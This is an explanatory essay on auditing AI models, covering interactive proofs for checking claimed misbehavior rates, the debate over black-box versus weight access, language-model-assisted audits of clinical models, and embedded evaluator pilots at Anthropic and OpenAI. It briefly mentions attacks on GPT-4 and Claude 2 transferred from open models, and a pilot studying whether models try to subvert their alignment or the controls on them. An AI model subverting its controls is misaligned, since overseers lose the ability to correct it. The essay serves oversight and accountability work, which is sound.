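Even if every answer came with a proof, an auditor working alone would need on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations to detect an error of size $g$ in a model's claimed rate of misbehavior. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows that the model's owner can do most of this work, even if the auditor doesn't trust the owner.

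Suppose a developer claims that 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and an auditor wants to know whether the claim is off by a percentage point. They agree on a random list of 10,000 prompts. The developer runs the model on all of them, grades the answers and sends the auditor every grade. If the developer has shifted the harmful rate by a point, at least 100 grades must be false. The auditor secretly picks 300 of the prompts at random, runs and grades them, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one false grade. The list itself has a sampling error of about 0.4 points.

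The owner's work grows as $1/g^2$ and the auditor's as $1/g$, so halving $g$ only doubles the auditor's work. Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor's work can't grow more slowly than $1/g$. Their full protocol also exchanges far less data than sending a list of every grade would.

The saving depends on where the prompts come from. If a public program generates them from random numbers that the two sides can set, the auditor has to generate only the 300 it checks. The random numbers should come from something neither side controls, such as a lottery drawn after the developer has fixed the model. Any number of auditors can then use the same list and grades, as long as each keeps its own choice of checks secret. If the prompts have to come from real users, the auditor still has to collect on the order of $1/g^2$ of them. Couteau and colleagues prove that no help from the owner can reduce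 that number, so only the number of evaluations falls to $1/g$.

Generated prompts are cheaper to audit with, but they may not resemble what people ask. Graders can also disagree, and if the developer's and the auditor's grades differ by two points on average, the method is guaranteed to work only for errors larger than four points. The method also assumes that the model doesn't change after the developer sees the list. Requiring the developer to commit to the weights and prove that they produced the answers could enforce this.

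### Is a black box enough?

How much of this an audit needs is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and list five limitations. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in a 2024 post on the blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*, that they are wrong about all five.

O'Neil accepts that queries can't separate a model from its filters, explain decisions poorly, and offer little help with fixing a fault, but objects that an audit is supposed to find out whether something is going wrong. If a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly, auditors should show that it does and leave engineers to find the cause. Paying the same people to do both would give them a reason to look for problems they can fix.

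Casper and colleagues are more concerned with failures that nobody has seen yet. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model most strongly towards a bad answer, instead of trying changes blindly. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on open models and reusing the results. The weights can also provide evidence that a failure won't happen. For example, if no classifier can tell from a model's activations whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics. This is stronger evidence against pandering than even-handed replies to a few hundred prompts.

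O'Neil and Casper and colleagues are mostly judging different claims. O'Neil wants to know how a system treats known groups of people on average, which can be measured from its outputs. Casper and colleagues also want to know whether a failure is absent and what causes a decision, and outputs usually aren't enough to establish either. O'Neil's audits also use all the historical data available, sometimes because a regulator has demanded it, so they show how the system treated real people. An outsider who sends prompts to a chatbot through an API has no such record.

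O'Neil disagrees with Casper and colleagues about a system that passes tests for discrimination but reasons badly. O'Neil accepts such a system if it passes consistently. That seems right for a lender whose future applicants will resemble past ones, but it is riskier for a language model, because users can send it anything. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and Feng and Stiller's proof suggests that certifying that no prompt leaks a secret may be impractical even with a full description of the model.

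Two studies of small medical models suggest that access to the weights sometimes adds nothing to access to the predictions. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks of up to 38,401 weights on simulated stroke patients and planted an unusual relationship in many of them. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well from a network's predictions as from its weights. When it had to read the weights without running code, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights. Only repairing a biased network required the weights, and GPT-6 Astra did worst at that task.

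A second study that November, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used records from a real stroke trial. Liu and Yang built eight models that predict patients' outcomes, then made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as underestimating the risk for some group of patients. Astra saw only the predictions and didn't know which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. A script written for the task found all 24.

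Astra also raised many false alarms. Of its 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all. On models without a planted flaw, Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run. Queries can expose these errors too, since a program can test each report on the model before anyone acts on it.

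Both studies support O'Neil's position for models with a couple of dozen inputs and common flaws. Each planted group in the second study contained 6% to 13% of patients, so 50 patients picked at random would include at least one member of a given group at least 95% of the time. The prompt also named the three kinds of problem to look for. A flaw that makes a language model reveal a secret on one prompt in 4,096 is much harder to find, and the auditor may not know what to look for.

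### Who gets inside

Casper and colleagues propose ways to give outsiders deeper access without leaking the weights. A developer could run an auditor's analyses on its own servers through a special API, or invite auditors to work on site, as nuclear facilities do with international inspectors. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could work much as they do in financial auditing.

In 2026, AI companies began to move towards on-site access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Amodei said evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice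 Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, objected to the redactions and warned that auditors who work alongside staff become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo also said auditors need access to people more than to documents.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A model could do damage inside the company before its release, and some dangers depend on how well the company monitors its models. Auditors can't check either of these by querying a public API.

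OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

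Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had limited it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

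These arrangements are voluntary. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
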